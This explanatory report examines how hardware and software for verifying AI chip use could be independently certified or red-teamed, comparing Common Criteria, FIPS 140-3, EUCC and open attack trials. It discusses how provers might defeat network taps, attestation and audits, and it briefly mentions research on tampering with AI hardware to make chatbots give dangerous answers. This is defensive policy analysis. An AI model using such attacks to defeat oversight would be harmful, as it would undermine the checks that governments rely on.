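# Independent red-team certification for AI verification hardware and software

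## AI verification tools and what certifying one would mean

AI verification is the use of technical evidence to check what a company or government does with its AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run large AI models. An AI verification tool is hardware or software that produces this evidence, such as a signed message from a chip or a record of the electricity a data centre draws. Under independent red-team certification, a red team (people paid or authorised to attack a system to find its weaknesses) would try to defeat the tool before anyone relied on it. A body other than the tool's maker would then formally state which attacks the tool had withstood. Computer security has had certification schemes for decades. The best known are Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, and FIPS 140, the US and Canadian standard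 for testing cryptographic modules, the components that hold keys and encrypt data. AI verification tools are much newer, and how much of the older practice suits them is an open question.

### Provers, verifiers and claims

The prover is the party whose AI activity is being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. For example, a cloud company that bought chips under an export licence might be the prover, and the government that granted the licence might be the verifier. Two rival countries that had accepted the same limit on AI development would each be both prover and verifier.

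The verifier may need no special technology within one country. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argued in a 2026 report that the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce domestic rules today. That threat is weak between countries, so governments that wanted a reliable agreement now would probably have to fall back on large-scale inspections or on shutting down data centres. IFP also points to nuclear arms control, where states often refused to sign an agreement until they could check that the other side was complying.

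The prover has to establish a specific claim, and three examples recur. The first is that certain chips are in the data centre named in the export licence. The second is that a cluster ran only inference, meaning that it answered requests with a finished model and did not train a new one. The third is that the model loaded on certain machines is the one that passed an agreed set of safety tests. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a 2026 essay by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm that builds such tools, adds the more demanding claim that a training run is following agreed code and data. Amodo says its list is not final and asks companies and governments which claims they need most.

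A verifier who could read everything on the prover's machines could settle any of these quickly. No prover will allow that, because the same machines hold customers' data and the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and the most valuable thing an AI company owns. So the designers aim for what they call structured transparency, in which the parties agree on a short list of facts that outsiders may check and everything else stays hidden. To get a verification tool installed, a certificate must satisfy both the verifier, who worries that the prover will fool the device, and the prover, who worries that the device is really for spying.

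The device also has to work in a building that the prover owns and staffs with its own engineers. IFP observes that any agreement that needs verification gives both sides strong incentives to defect, including by tampering with the equipment. The most likely attacker is the building's owner, whereas most commercial security products protect their owners against outsiders.

### How the tools produce evidence

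Attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it is running. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor meant to keep its contents safe even from the machine's operator. The maker puts a secret key into the chip at the factory. When the machine starts, each layer of software computes a digital fingerprint of the next layer before handing over control, and the chip stores these fingerprints. The verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. If the signature matches the maker's records and the fingerprints are the expected ones, the verifier has evidence that a genuine chip is running known software. If the chip also signs a fingerprint of the model's weights, the evidence extends to the model. This evidence depends on the key staying secret, and researchers with physical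 access have extracted keys from several commercial products. IFP's list of promising tools includes sturdier versions of Confidential Computing, Nvidia's existing attestation product.

A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing its signed reply. If the round trip takes time t and the signal travels at speed v, the chip is at most vt/2 away. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within roughly 1,000 km. Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must lie where the circles overlap. Network congestion can only widen the circles, so a slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved. A fast reply is good evidence that it has not gone far, provided that the chip's key is still inside the chip. Dorsey (2026) reports in a Heritage Foundation commentary,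 *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100 chips.

A network tap is a device on a data cable that copies or fingerprints the traffic passing through. A verifier can use its record to check the prover's claims by recomputation. The prover declares which model and inputs each job used. The verifier picks a few jobs at random, has a server that both sides trust run them again, and compares the results with what the tap recorded. If the prover has misdescribed a fraction f of the jobs and the verifier reruns n of them, the chance of catching at least one false description is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With one job in a hundred misdescribed, 300 reruns give a chance of about 95 per cent. This calculation assumes that the tap captured all the traffic, that the prover could not predict the sample, and that rerunning a misdescribed job always reveals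 the mismatch, and an attacker would target those assumptions.

Power metering is cruder and less intrusive. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips working in step, so their power use tends to rise and fall together, whereas power use during inference follows user demand. A meter on the existing electrical equipment can record the pattern, and software can infer from it which kind of work the chips are doing. Provers may accept the meter because it does not access the model or the data. The result is a statistical guess, though, so a tester would want to know how often it is wrong on both honestly declared and disguised workloads.

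Tamper-evident enclosures are boxes, seals and wire meshes that keep a lasting mark when someone opens or drills them. An inspector records the seal's unique pattern at installation and checks it against that record on the next visit. Some enclosures also erase the cryptographic keys inside when a sensor detects an intrusion. An enclosure protects the tap, meter or chip that produces evidence about AI work, but produces no such evidence itself. A verifier who cannot be in the room has few other ways of knowing that nobody has altered the device since the last inspection.

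IFP describes another design, AI inspectors, which are trusted AI systems that would examine a prover's confidential records, give a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then lose their memory of what they had read. Designers expect to combine tools, so that a prover would have to defeat several at once. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, a plan from a startup in the field, pairs the claim about location with the hardware's identity, the claim about use with a declared list of jobs that the verifier checks against measurements, and the claim about the model with attestation. This complicates certification, because the verifier relies on the combination, while a verdict is easier to reach on a single component.

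### How ready the tools were in 2026

AI verification tools are not very mature. IFP estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, by what it calls optimistic measures, so the true number may be lower. It adds that most of the promising technologies had not yet become working prototypes.

The most detailed assessment is Amodo's Verification SitRep, a status report that grades the parts of a system for classifying workloads by recomputation. According to Lucid Computing's account of the grades, the algorithms have made significant progress, but almost everything else needed for an installed system has not. Amodo grades four parts as not on track: the security of the recomputation server, the reporting of results, physical security and audits, and what it calls tap installation assurance, which is roughly the means of knowing that the taps are on the right cables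 and working as intended. It grades red-teaming of recomputation as not started. Lucid Computing markets itself as a remedy for this gap, so it has some interest in describing the gap as wide. But Amodo also builds recomputation systems, and its low grades are easier to believe because they are for its own line of work.

Some verification hardware is running. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with DiFR, which compares a model's output with a rerun while allowing for small numerical differences between machines. Lucid Computing is preparing two servers, with sixteen H100 chips in total, for an outside red team to attack. Lucid cautions that nobody has solved how to scale from two servers to a hundred thousand chips, and that the hardest parts are the number of devices on the cables and assurance about their installation.

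The work is short of money and direction as well as people. According to IFP, one top-end AI server may sell for several hundred thousand dollars and a full rack for more than $3 million, while an ideal cluster for prototyping might cost tens of millions. Red teams face these costs too, because they need hardware to attack. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper that sets out a first reference architecture, attributes part of the delay to the lack of a shared vision of what the tools are for. Its author invites readers to look for weaknesses in the design before anyone attacks it in a laboratory.

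There is little to certify yet. A tap or a meter could be tested now, but no complete system exists that can support the claim "only inference ran here" at the scale of a frontier data centre. I think most engineers would say certification is not premature, because makers are choosing their designs now and a requirement to survive attack is easier to meet before the design is fixed.

### Where the demand comes from

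On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers published a letter asking the US government to support international work on technology and governance that would make it possible to "deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier. IFP counts over 1,300 signatories among the employees of frontier AI companies. In IFP's reconstruction, the signatories reason that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this automation would pose serious risks, and that having the option to slow it down is a good response.

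IFP is lukewarm about the argument. It finds empirical support for the first part but thinks the other two rest more on qualitative reasoning, and it criticizes the letter for giving no specific justification for any of them. It still wants the tools built, whether or not the signatories are right, because fine-grained agreements need fine-grained checks. If a verifier can confirm only that a data centre is switched off, an agreement to control the speed of AI development becomes an agreement to pause it.

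The letter is not binding, but a legal duty may come sooner from export control, because of concern that smugglers are taking advanced chips to China. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a security mechanism for exported advanced AI chips. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), from July, would accept periodic on-site audits, periodic certifications by a company headquartered in the US that all its chips are accounted for, location checks by ping through a trusted landmark server, or other mechanisms that the Secretary of Commerce may choose.

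The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Its central clause, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Secretary up to a year after enactment to require mechanisms that enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has been diverted, "to the maximum extent practicable". Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that audits are only one option among several and that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Another difficulty is that the clause sets no test for "reliable" and names nobody to carry one out.

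The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has since said that Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could do the tracking, though they never put this in writing. He said so in an interview with MIT Technology Review, as relayed by Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. If Foster's account is true, the tracking is feasible but may still be untested, since a company can be able to ship a mechanism that no outsider has attacked. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treats the viability of location checks and their cost-effectiveness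 as separate questions, which seems right.

By July 2026 the bill was on its way into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Banks. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Faisal writes that the measure would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so a ping is still only one way to comply. The text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. The next day the Chinese financial news site CFi.CN reported in *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026) that the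 bill would oblige companies to keep strict track of chips to prevent smuggling, and that a vote could follow within the week.

On 30 November, before the vote, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Nvidia therefore makes both the chips and the software that can report on them.

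### Testing, accreditation, certification and red-teaming

In product security, certification is a formal statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product met stated requirements. The "certifications" in the July 2025 draft are declarations by the owner of the chips about its own stock, so they don't meet this definition even if they are honest. News reports call these declarations company "attestations", although no chip signs anything.

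Certification is distinct from testing and accreditation. Testing means running a product through a set procedure and recording the results. To test a network tap, for example, engineers send a known stream of traffic down the cable and count how much of it the tap recorded. Accreditation applies to the laboratory that does the testing. An official body examines the laboratory's staff, methods and equipment and recognises that it is competent to carry out that kind of test. An accredited laboratory can test a bad product, so its accreditation is not evidence that the products it tests are good.

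The sponsor of a red-team exercise sets a goal, such as making the tap's record differ from the traffic without anyone noticing, and leaves the method to the team. A test can show that the tap does what its designers intended, while a red team looks for flaws they did not foresee. This makes red-teaming more valuable than testing but harder to standardise. Two good teams may find different flaws, and a team that finds none may have been unlucky, short of time or not good enough. A certification scheme may or may not include red-teaming, so a buyer cannot tell from the phrase "independently certified" whether anyone tried to break the product.

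Common Criteria supplies three more terms. The security target states the security claims made for a product and the boundary of its evaluation. A protection profile is a shared set of security requirements for one category of product, such as network taps, so that buyers can compare rival products. Attack potential rates the skill, time, knowledge and equipment that evaluators assume an attacker has. A certificate using these terms might read: "Tap T, hardware revision 2 with firmware 3.1, meets the protection profile for network taps and resists attackers of moderate attack potential in the configuration described in its security target."

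That sentence is useful because it identifies an exact version, points to public requirements and states a limit on the attackers. A verifier who read it would still not know whether the installed tap runs firmware 3.1 or something newer, or whether every cable that matters has a tap, which is the installation problem that Amodo grades as not on track. The rating covers moderate attackers, and a prover with a government's resources may be far more capable. The recomputation server, which checks whether the record matches the declared job, may lie outside the boundary in the security target. Chips in a building that the prover never declared would not be covered at all. The prover would not learn whether the tap leaks customers' data unless the protection profile covers leaks. Showing that a cluster ran only inference takes several steps, and the certificate supports only one of them, that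 the tap resists moderate attackers.

The practitioner's blog Unmitigated Risk sensibly treats existing security certificates as a starting point for a buyer's questions to the vendor, because a certificate records what the evaluators examined and under what assumptions. For an AI verification tool, the questions would also go to the prover, who has less reason than the vendor to answer them.

Views differ on who should attack verification tools to test them. One view is that accredited laboratories should do it under a scheme like Common Criteria, which already has trained evaluators and certificates that many governments recognise. Another favours open trials, in which outside experts attack a working system and the organisers publish the results, including failures. A third is that each government should test the equipment itself, because no state will rely on a rival's laboratory or a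 stranger's report for its security.

Approaches to certification differ on four questions. The first is whether testing finds the flaws that matter or only those on the evaluator's list. The second is who chooses and pays the testers, since testers may favour whoever chooses them, pays them or gives them access, a problem called evaluator capture. The third is how long a result holds before the certificate goes stale, meaning that it remains in force even though the product, its use or the known attacks have changed. The fourth is what testers should publish and when, since a reported flaw could help someone cheat before the maker has repaired it.

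## The case for certification by accredited laboratories

A government that wants to rely on a network tap or an attesting chip rarely has the staff to take the device apart, and it has little reason to trust the maker's own tests. Supporters of accredited laboratories want governments to share one examination. The maker writes down exactly what the product does. An accredited laboratory tests that claim by a published method, and a public authority reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. Governments that belong to the scheme accept one another's certificates, and their purchasing rules require buyers to ask for one. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a survey of how Common Criteria evaluations go wrong, puts the usual cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars and the usual duration at months to years. The cost is about the price of one top-end AI server, which seems bearable for a device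 that an export licence or a treaty might depend on.

The written claim matters most when something goes wrong. If a verifier discovers after two years that a tap missed some traffic, both sides can look up whether the maker claimed complete capture, and at what data rate. The published method lets buyers compare rival taps, which is harder to do with red-team results, and lets one laboratory repeat another's tests. A laboratory can also sign a confidentiality agreement to read design documents and source code that few makers would give to the public.

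Laws can also refer to a certificate. When US agencies buy products for national security systems, the products must be certified against protection profiles from the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), which runs the US Common Criteria scheme. US law also requires federal agencies to use FIPS 140 modules when they protect sensitive data with cryptography. The Chip Security Act lacks a test of "reliable verification", and a protection profile could supply one. The Commerce Department would name the profile, and exporters would have to use products that meet it.

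The laboratories have already dealt with devices that, like verification tools, must work in the hands of the party being checked rather than protect their owner. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a set of scoring rules from the EU's cybersecurity agency, has an annex on tachographs, the devices that record how long a lorry driver has been at the wheel. The haulier owns the lorry, the driver sits next to the device all day, and either may gain from a false record. A tap in a prover's data centre is in much the same position, although its attackers may be far better funded.

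### A Common Criteria evaluation, step by step

The maker begins with the security target, a document that states the product's security claims and the depth of examination the maker has agreed to. Evaluators call the part of the product inside its boundary the target of evaluation, and everything else belongs to the "operational environment". The maker usually takes most of the security target from a protection profile. Evaluators examine only what is in the security target, so the choice of what to include is important.

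The laboratory first checks whether the security target makes sense. The certifying authority can also object, and it sometimes makes the maker widen a claim. For example, the revision history of one published Canadian security target includes the entry "Expanded the TOE boundary to address certifier ORs", where TOE is the target of evaluation and ORs are the reviewers' formal observations.

Next the maker submits its evidence, which describes the interfaces to the product's security functions, identifies the exact build under test, and includes the customer manuals for secure setup. According to Patel, who worked at an accredited US laboratory from 2019 to 2021, these documents often go back and forth several times. Marketing datasheets that explain what a product is for are not enough, because the evaluator needs to know what each interface does.

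Then the evaluators unpack the product and follow the maker's manual until they reach the configuration that the security target describes. Sometimes the manual is wrong and they have to reset the device and start again. They spend most of the remaining time testing whether the product refuses what it should, such as broken digital certificates, wrong passwords and forbidden settings. They also compare the written claims with the product's behaviour. In Patel's illustration, a security target lists twelve ways of encrypting a connection but the device offers nine, so the maker must change the product or amend the claim.

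After the prescribed tests, evaluators carry out a vulnerability analysis, the part of Common Criteria closest to red-teaming. They search public sources for known flaws that might affect the product, hypothesize how an attacker could use them, and try those attacks. At higher levels of assurance, they also search the design documents and source code for new flaws. Finding unknown flaws can't be reduced to a checklist, so the results depend a good deal on the evaluators' skill and the time left in the schedule.

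The laboratory records all of this in an evaluation technical report, which goes to the national certifying authority and stays unpublished. If the authority is satisfied, it issues the certificate and publishes the security target and a certification report summarising the result. From these an outsider can learn what the maker claimed and that the laboratory agreed, but usually not how hard the laboratory tried. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023), in *sec-certs*, used the published documents to study every Common Criteria certificate they could find, 1,631 active and 3,725 archived.

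A certificate covers one version of a product in one configuration. Even within that scope, evaluators mostly test one requirement at a time, so nobody may have checked how two features interact. The evaluators also never see the device installed in a customer's building.

### Assurance levels and exact conformance

Common Criteria traditionally grades evaluations on seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7. The level measures how thoroughly evaluators examined the product, not how many security features it has. At EAL2 they work from a basic description of the design, at EAL4 they also read some of the source code, and at EAL7 the maker must supply a mathematical proof about the design. Evaluators assume an attacker of basic strength up to EAL3, "enhanced-basic" at EAL4, moderate at EAL5, and high at EAL6 and EAL7. A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means the maker added individual requirements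 from a higher level.

Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues found that some requirements are associated with fewer and less severe flaws, which suggests that more scrutiny may be worth paying for. But the laboratories' experience at the higher levels is mostly with smartcards. *Chain of trust* (Janovsky, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2024) reports that half of the active certificates are at EAL4 or above, and that smartcards make up 72 per cent of that half. The laboratories therefore know a great deal about attacking small chips, which is useful for the chip that holds a tap's signing key but less so for a rack of AI servers.

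The US scheme no longer uses evaluation assurance levels (EALs). Under that system, the maker writes the test plan and evaluators check how well it covers the maker's own specification, so two firewalls at EAL4 may have passed different tests of different claims. NIAP replaced the levels with exact conformance. Every product in a category must meet the same protection profile, with no requirement added or left out, and every laboratory runs the tests the profile prescribes. The 2022 edition of Common Criteria made exact conformance part of the international standard.

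Certification by accredited laboratories has two advantages for AI verification. A maker can't quietly drop inconvenient requirements. It also knows the tests in advance, so it can run them itself and design the device to pass. Patel sorts evaluation failures into nine classes and traces seven of them to decisions that a product team controls. Teams building verification tools are making those decisions now.

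The drawback is that the vulnerability analysis in evaluations against US profiles assumes a basic attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. A government trying to hide a training run doesn't fit that description. The case for laboratory certification is stronger if it combines the uniform profile of the American scheme with the strong attacker assumed in European smartcard testing.

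### How evaluators score an attacker

Attack potential is a points system. Under ENISA's rules for hardware in a protective box, which is probably the closest existing category to a tap, evaluators score the attacker's time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access to samples, equipment and window of opportunity. They score the attack in two phases. Identification means inventing the attack and showing that it works, and exploitation means repeating it on another unit with the inventor's written instructions.

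Suppose an expert needs three weeks of work, some restricted documents and a working test unit to devise an attack, and someone less skilled can then repeat it in a day on a unit in service. Four of the six factors would score as follows.

| Factor | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 3 (up to a month) | 2 (up to a day) |
| Expertise | 2 (expert) | 1 (proficient) |
| Knowledge of the design | 2 (restricted) | 0 (nothing further) |
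| Samples | 2 (functional) | 4 (fully operational) |
| Subtotal | 9 | 7 |

The attack has 16 points before the evaluators add points for equipment and opportunity. If I(a) and E(a) are the full totals for an attack a, the product's resistance depends on the smallest value of I(a) + E(a) among the attacks that work, though evaluators can only consider attacks they have thought of. In the general Common Criteria method, that minimum must be at least 10 for a product to resist an attacker with basic attack potential, 14 for enhanced-basic, 20 for moderate and 25 for high. Hardware categories have their own point tables and thresholds.

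The laboratory documents its reasons for the score, and the developer may challenge them. If they can't agree, the certifying authority decides. This is an advantage over a private red-team report, where the client and the testers settle the severity of a finding between themselves.

The scale is less useful for rating the attackers that matter most here. ENISA's top band for time begins at one month, which the rules define as 180 hours of work, so an attack that took a state laboratory three years to invent scores the same five points for identification time as one that took six weeks. The total also combines the difficulty of inventing an attack with the difficulty of repeating it. A prover with thousands of identical taps has to invent the attack only once, so an attack that is hard to invent but trivial to repeat is much worse for the verifier than its total suggests. A profile for AI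 verification tools could ask laboratories to publish the two subtotals separately.

### What other countries recognise

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement had 36 participating countries by August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Some run schemes that issue certificates, while others only accept them. Cyprus joined as an accepting country that summer, and its Digital Security Authority says the arrangement's first aim is for evaluations to meet "high and consistent standards". In principle, a maker can have its tap tested once, for example in the Netherlands, and sell it as a certified product in India and Canada.

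But the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* explains that the arrangement covers certificates only up to EAL2, or up to EAL4 where the product meets a collaborative protection profile, which an international technical community writes under the arrangement's rules. For any other certificate above EAL2, the other members need to recognise only the EAL2 part. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, Germany's certifying authority prints a note on each certificate explaining how far the arrangement covers it.

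EAL4 assumes an enhanced-basic attacker, so no certificate combines the widest recognition with testing against the strongest attackers. Governments that wanted both for AI verification tools would have to negotiate a separate agreement, as a group of European states once did for smartcards and similar devices. China has adopted the text of Common Criteria as a national standard but is outside the recognition arrangement, so an American and a Chinese laboratory could use the same standard without either government accepting the other's certificate.

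Not every member thinks the effort is worthwhile. The UK stopped issuing certificates in 2019, though it still accepts those issued by other countries. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant to security as a whole, and that British demand for certification was limited. Supporters of laboratory certification can reply that demand depends on purchasing rules, and that a verification agreement would create demand of its own.

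### FIPS 140-3

FIPS 140-3 is narrower and more prescriptive than Common Criteria. It applies only to the cryptographic module inside a product and sets four security levels. Level 1 requires approved algorithms and production-grade components, but no special physical protection. Level 2 adds a seal, coating or similar feature that shows tampering, and requires operators to authenticate by role. At Level 3, the module must detect someone opening it and erase its keys, and must identify each operator individually. Level 4 requires a complete protective envelope and defences against abnormal temperatures and voltages. A module also receives ratings for separate areas of the standard. For example, one of Apple's modules now under review combines an overall Level 2 with Level 3 for physical security.

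Testing starts with the module's algorithms. A server run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sends out sets of inputs, the module processes them, and the server compares the results with the correct answers. An accredited laboratory then tests the module as a whole. It checks the documents and source code against the standard, triggers the self-tests, examines how the module creates and destroys keys, and inspects the casing at the security levels that require it. NIST notes that the government has no detailed information about the module during this stage.

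The laboratory pays a fee and submits its report to the Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which the US and Canadian governments run jointly. Government reviewers read the report and send back questions. On 30 November 2026, NIST listed 172 modules at this stage. Around 70 of them were in "comment resolution", meaning that the reviewers had raised points that were still unsettled, so the review is evidently substantive. At the end, both governments sign the certificate, which carries a statement that the certification mark does not imply endorsement of the product (NIST, 2025).

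A FIPS 140-3 validation includes no open-ended search for unknown flaws, and it doesn't test whether the product around the module serves its purpose. NIST's list of modules in laboratories includes a packet-capture appliance from cPacket Networks, which records network traffic much as a verification tap would. The laboratory has had it since May 2024. If it passes, buyers will know that it encrypts and signs properly, but not whether it records every packet, as a verifier would need it to.

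The same lists show that companies from a rival state will put products through American review when a sale depends on it, which partly answers the worry that rivals will never submit to each other's laboratories. Alibaba Cloud and Hikvision, two Chinese companies, had modules under US government review in November 2026. They presumably want customers who require the certificate, so this is weak evidence about what the Chinese government would accept for equipment in its own data centres.

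### The European scheme

EUCC, an EU scheme that still uses Common Criteria evaluations, gives the older practice a legal basis. A European Commission regulation created it in 2024, and it began to apply in February 2025. Certificates are graded either "substantial", which corresponds to a basic attacker, or "high", which covers attackers from enhanced-basic upwards. Only a national authority, or a body acting with its approval, can issue a "high" certificate.

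The larger change comes after a certificate is issued. The international arrangement leaves maintaining the certificate largely to the maker, but EUCC obliges the certificate holder to watch for new vulnerabilities. If one may affect the product, the holder must analyse it, including the attack potential needed to exploit it, and report to the certification body. If the flaw is exploitable, the holder must also propose a remedy. The certification body can suspend or withdraw the certificate. A maker can also have its patching process evaluated along with the product, so that urgent patches need not wait for a new evaluation.

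An EUCC certificate lasts at most five years unless the national authority approves a longer period. The international portal also archives certificates after five years, but the EUCC limit applies to the certificate itself.

For AI verification, the duty to report flaws may be the most valuable part of the European scheme. The maker of a tap will often hear of a flaw first, and the maker's paying customer may be the prover. Without a legal duty to report, the verifier could learn of the flaw after everyone else, including the prover.

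### AI hardware that already holds certificates

Some of the chips that verification would rely on have been through these procedures. Corsec, the consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the application, reports in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* that the H100 has FIPS 140-3 validation at Level 2, under certificate 5446. The announcement is undated, but the laboratory atsec lists its own certificates in *Cryptographic Testing*, which dates number 5445 to 28 July 2026 and number 5461 to 5 August. The H100's certificate was therefore probably issued around then, more than four years after Nvidia announced the chip.

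This helps attestation, which depends on the chip signing correctly and guarding its key. But Level 2 requires only that tampering leave evidence, which helps only if someone inspects the chip. A prover may have months alone with it between inspections. A verifier who wanted the keys erased during an attack would have to require Level 3 or put the whole server in an enclosure that erases them.

Nvidia has also submitted the security module of its newer Vera processor. *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, from Masaryk University's certificate-tracking project sec-certs, shows that the module entered the fee stage on 21 August 2026, joined the review queue four days later, and was under review from 16 September until at least 6 November. The module was not on NIST's list of 30 November, so it may have passed, or it may be among the nine that NIST keeps off the public list.

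Nvidia's virtualization software for cars, which keeps several virtual machines apart on one computer, has a Dutch Common Criteria certificate at EAL4+, valid from February 2026 to February 2031 (sec-certs, *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1*). Its security target excludes malicious instructions that run inside a virtual machine and affect only that machine. This limit is reasonable for a product meant to separate machines, but someone who read only "EAL4+" might suppose that the software protects each machine's contents from attack. Because the certificate claims no protection profile, other members of the recognition arrangement only have to treat it as EAL2.

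### A security target for a network tap

Suppose a maker wants to certify a tap of the kind proposed for checking AI workloads, which signs its record of the traffic and sends it to the recomputation server. The security target would have to define the boundary, the assumptions, the claims and the attacker. The maker could define each of these in a way that is useful to the verifier, or in a way that is true but almost worthless.

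| Part of the security target | A useful choice | A choice that nearly empties the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | The whole device: housing, cable connection, fingerprinting hardware, clock, signing key and update mechanism | Only the software library that signs the records |
| Assumptions | Inspectors confirm the cabling; the recomputation server works correctly | The site owner protects the device and its staff are trustworthy |
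| Claims for the verifier | The tap records all traffic up to a stated rate and reports any gap | The tap signs whatever it has recorded |
| Claims for the prover | Nothing leaves the tap except the agreed fingerprints | No claim about leaks |
| Attacker | The prover, with high attack potential and long physical access | An outsider on the network with basic attack potential |

The assumptions in a profile deserve the most suspicion because they are easy to mistake for background. The existing shared profile for network devices, which laboratories apply to routers and switches, assumes that the customer keeps the device physically safe and that its administrators are trustworthy. It also offers no assurance about protecting the traffic that passes through an ordinary device. These terms suit a bank buying a router, but in a prover's data centre the customer is the suspected attacker and the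 passing traffic is what the verifier needs assurance about. A tap could be validly certified against that profile, and the verifier would still have learned almost nothing about AI workloads.

Patel describes how this happens in ordinary products. A security target can assign a function to the operational environment, for instance by stating that a separate company directory will check passwords, and the evaluators then don't test that function. Each such exclusion may be reasonable, but with enough of them the evaluation covers very little. For the tap, it is fair to leave the recomputation server to another certificate, but if the maker also excludes the clock, the housing and the cable connection, the laboratory has little left to attack.

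The security target needs to define the attacker carefully, because the verifier, or an intelligence service behind it, could also be an attacker. If the target lists only the prover, it will satisfy the verifier but give the data centre's owner a good reason to refuse the device.

The maker could build the tap around a security chip that already has a certificate and reuse that result, which Common Criteria calls composite evaluation. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the German and Dutch certifying authorities require the oldest certificate in such a stack to be reassessed every 18 months. The tap could also send a signed report, on request, of which firmware it runs and whether it is still in the configuration the laboratory tested. Patel recommends a status command of this kind for all certified products. It would let a remote verifier check the device on the cable, as long as the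 signing key is safe.

The best protection against an empty certificate is to keep the maker from choosing the boundary of the evaluation and the attacker the product must resist. Governments, AI companies and laboratories could set both before any product is submitted, by jointly writing a protection profile for taps and insisting on exact conformance. Provers and verifiers could then argue about a public draft rather than each other's equipment. Collaborative profiles already go through public comment.

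They aren't quick, though. The group responsible for dedicated security components, the chips that store keys and other secrets, released its first draft on assumptions and threats in December 2016 and the finished profile in September 2020. The biometrics group took about a year to get from the public draft of its profile to the published version. A group that started on taps now might finish in 2028 or 2030, and the first evaluation against its profile couldn't begin until then.

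Taps, enclosures and attesting chips suit this method because someone can list what they must do and test each item. It does not suit a power meter used to infer whether a cluster is training or answering requests, or an AI inspector that reads confidential records. Patel regards machine-learning components as an open problem for Common Criteria because their behaviour is learned and changes whenever the weights do, and because it isn't clear what a requirement for a classifier should specify. The obvious candidate is a maximum error rate, but laboratories would then have to agree on the workloads over which to measure it, including workloads that a prover has disguised.

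## The case for open attack trials with published results

A laboratory needs a list of requirements before it can test a product, and for some AI verification tools nobody can write a good list yet. Supporters of open attack trials would let outsiders attack a working system in realistic surroundings without waiting for that list.

Makers and evaluators draw up their checklists from flaws they already know about, so a product that passes is free of familiar mistakes. But products are often compromised later through a flaw that wasn't on the list. A skilled attacker who wants to win and can follow a hunch for weeks is the person most likely to find it. Firewalls have had decades of hostile users, and their protection profiles reflect what the industry learned from them. Network taps for AI data centres have had almost none, so a profile written for them today would contain much guesswork.

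While a tool is new, finding its failures is also more useful than certifying it. If a tap fails in 2027, its maker can still change the design, and rival makers who read about the failure can check their own. Far fewer people learn from a failed Common Criteria evaluation, because the laboratory's report stays unpublished. Open trials can start as soon as there is something to attack, without waiting years for a shared profile.

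Verification systems combine several tools, and it is hard to predict how a combination will fail by studying its parts. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers in May 2026, concludes that attestation from trusted hardware will probably not be enough on its own when a state controls the data centre. It recommends combining approaches that rest on different assumptions and fail in different ways. AI hardware can also fail in ways that existing certificates do not address. A FIPS 140 certificate, for example, offers no assurance about a chatbot's answers. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that in October 2026 researchers showed that attackers could tamper with the hardware under major AI models so that chatbots gave faulty and dangerous answers.

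### What earlier hardware contests found

The best evidence for open trials comes from a contest that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held from July to October 2020. In the Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT) bug bounty, outsiders attacked experimental processors designed to block common software attacks on hardware weaknesses. DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021) describes how the design teams emulated their processors on reprogrammable chips in Amazon's cloud and loaded them with programs containing flaws that would be exploitable on an ordinary processor. The attackers, recruited through the security company Synack, could target those flaws or write any vulnerable program of their own and try to exploit it despite the processor's security claims.

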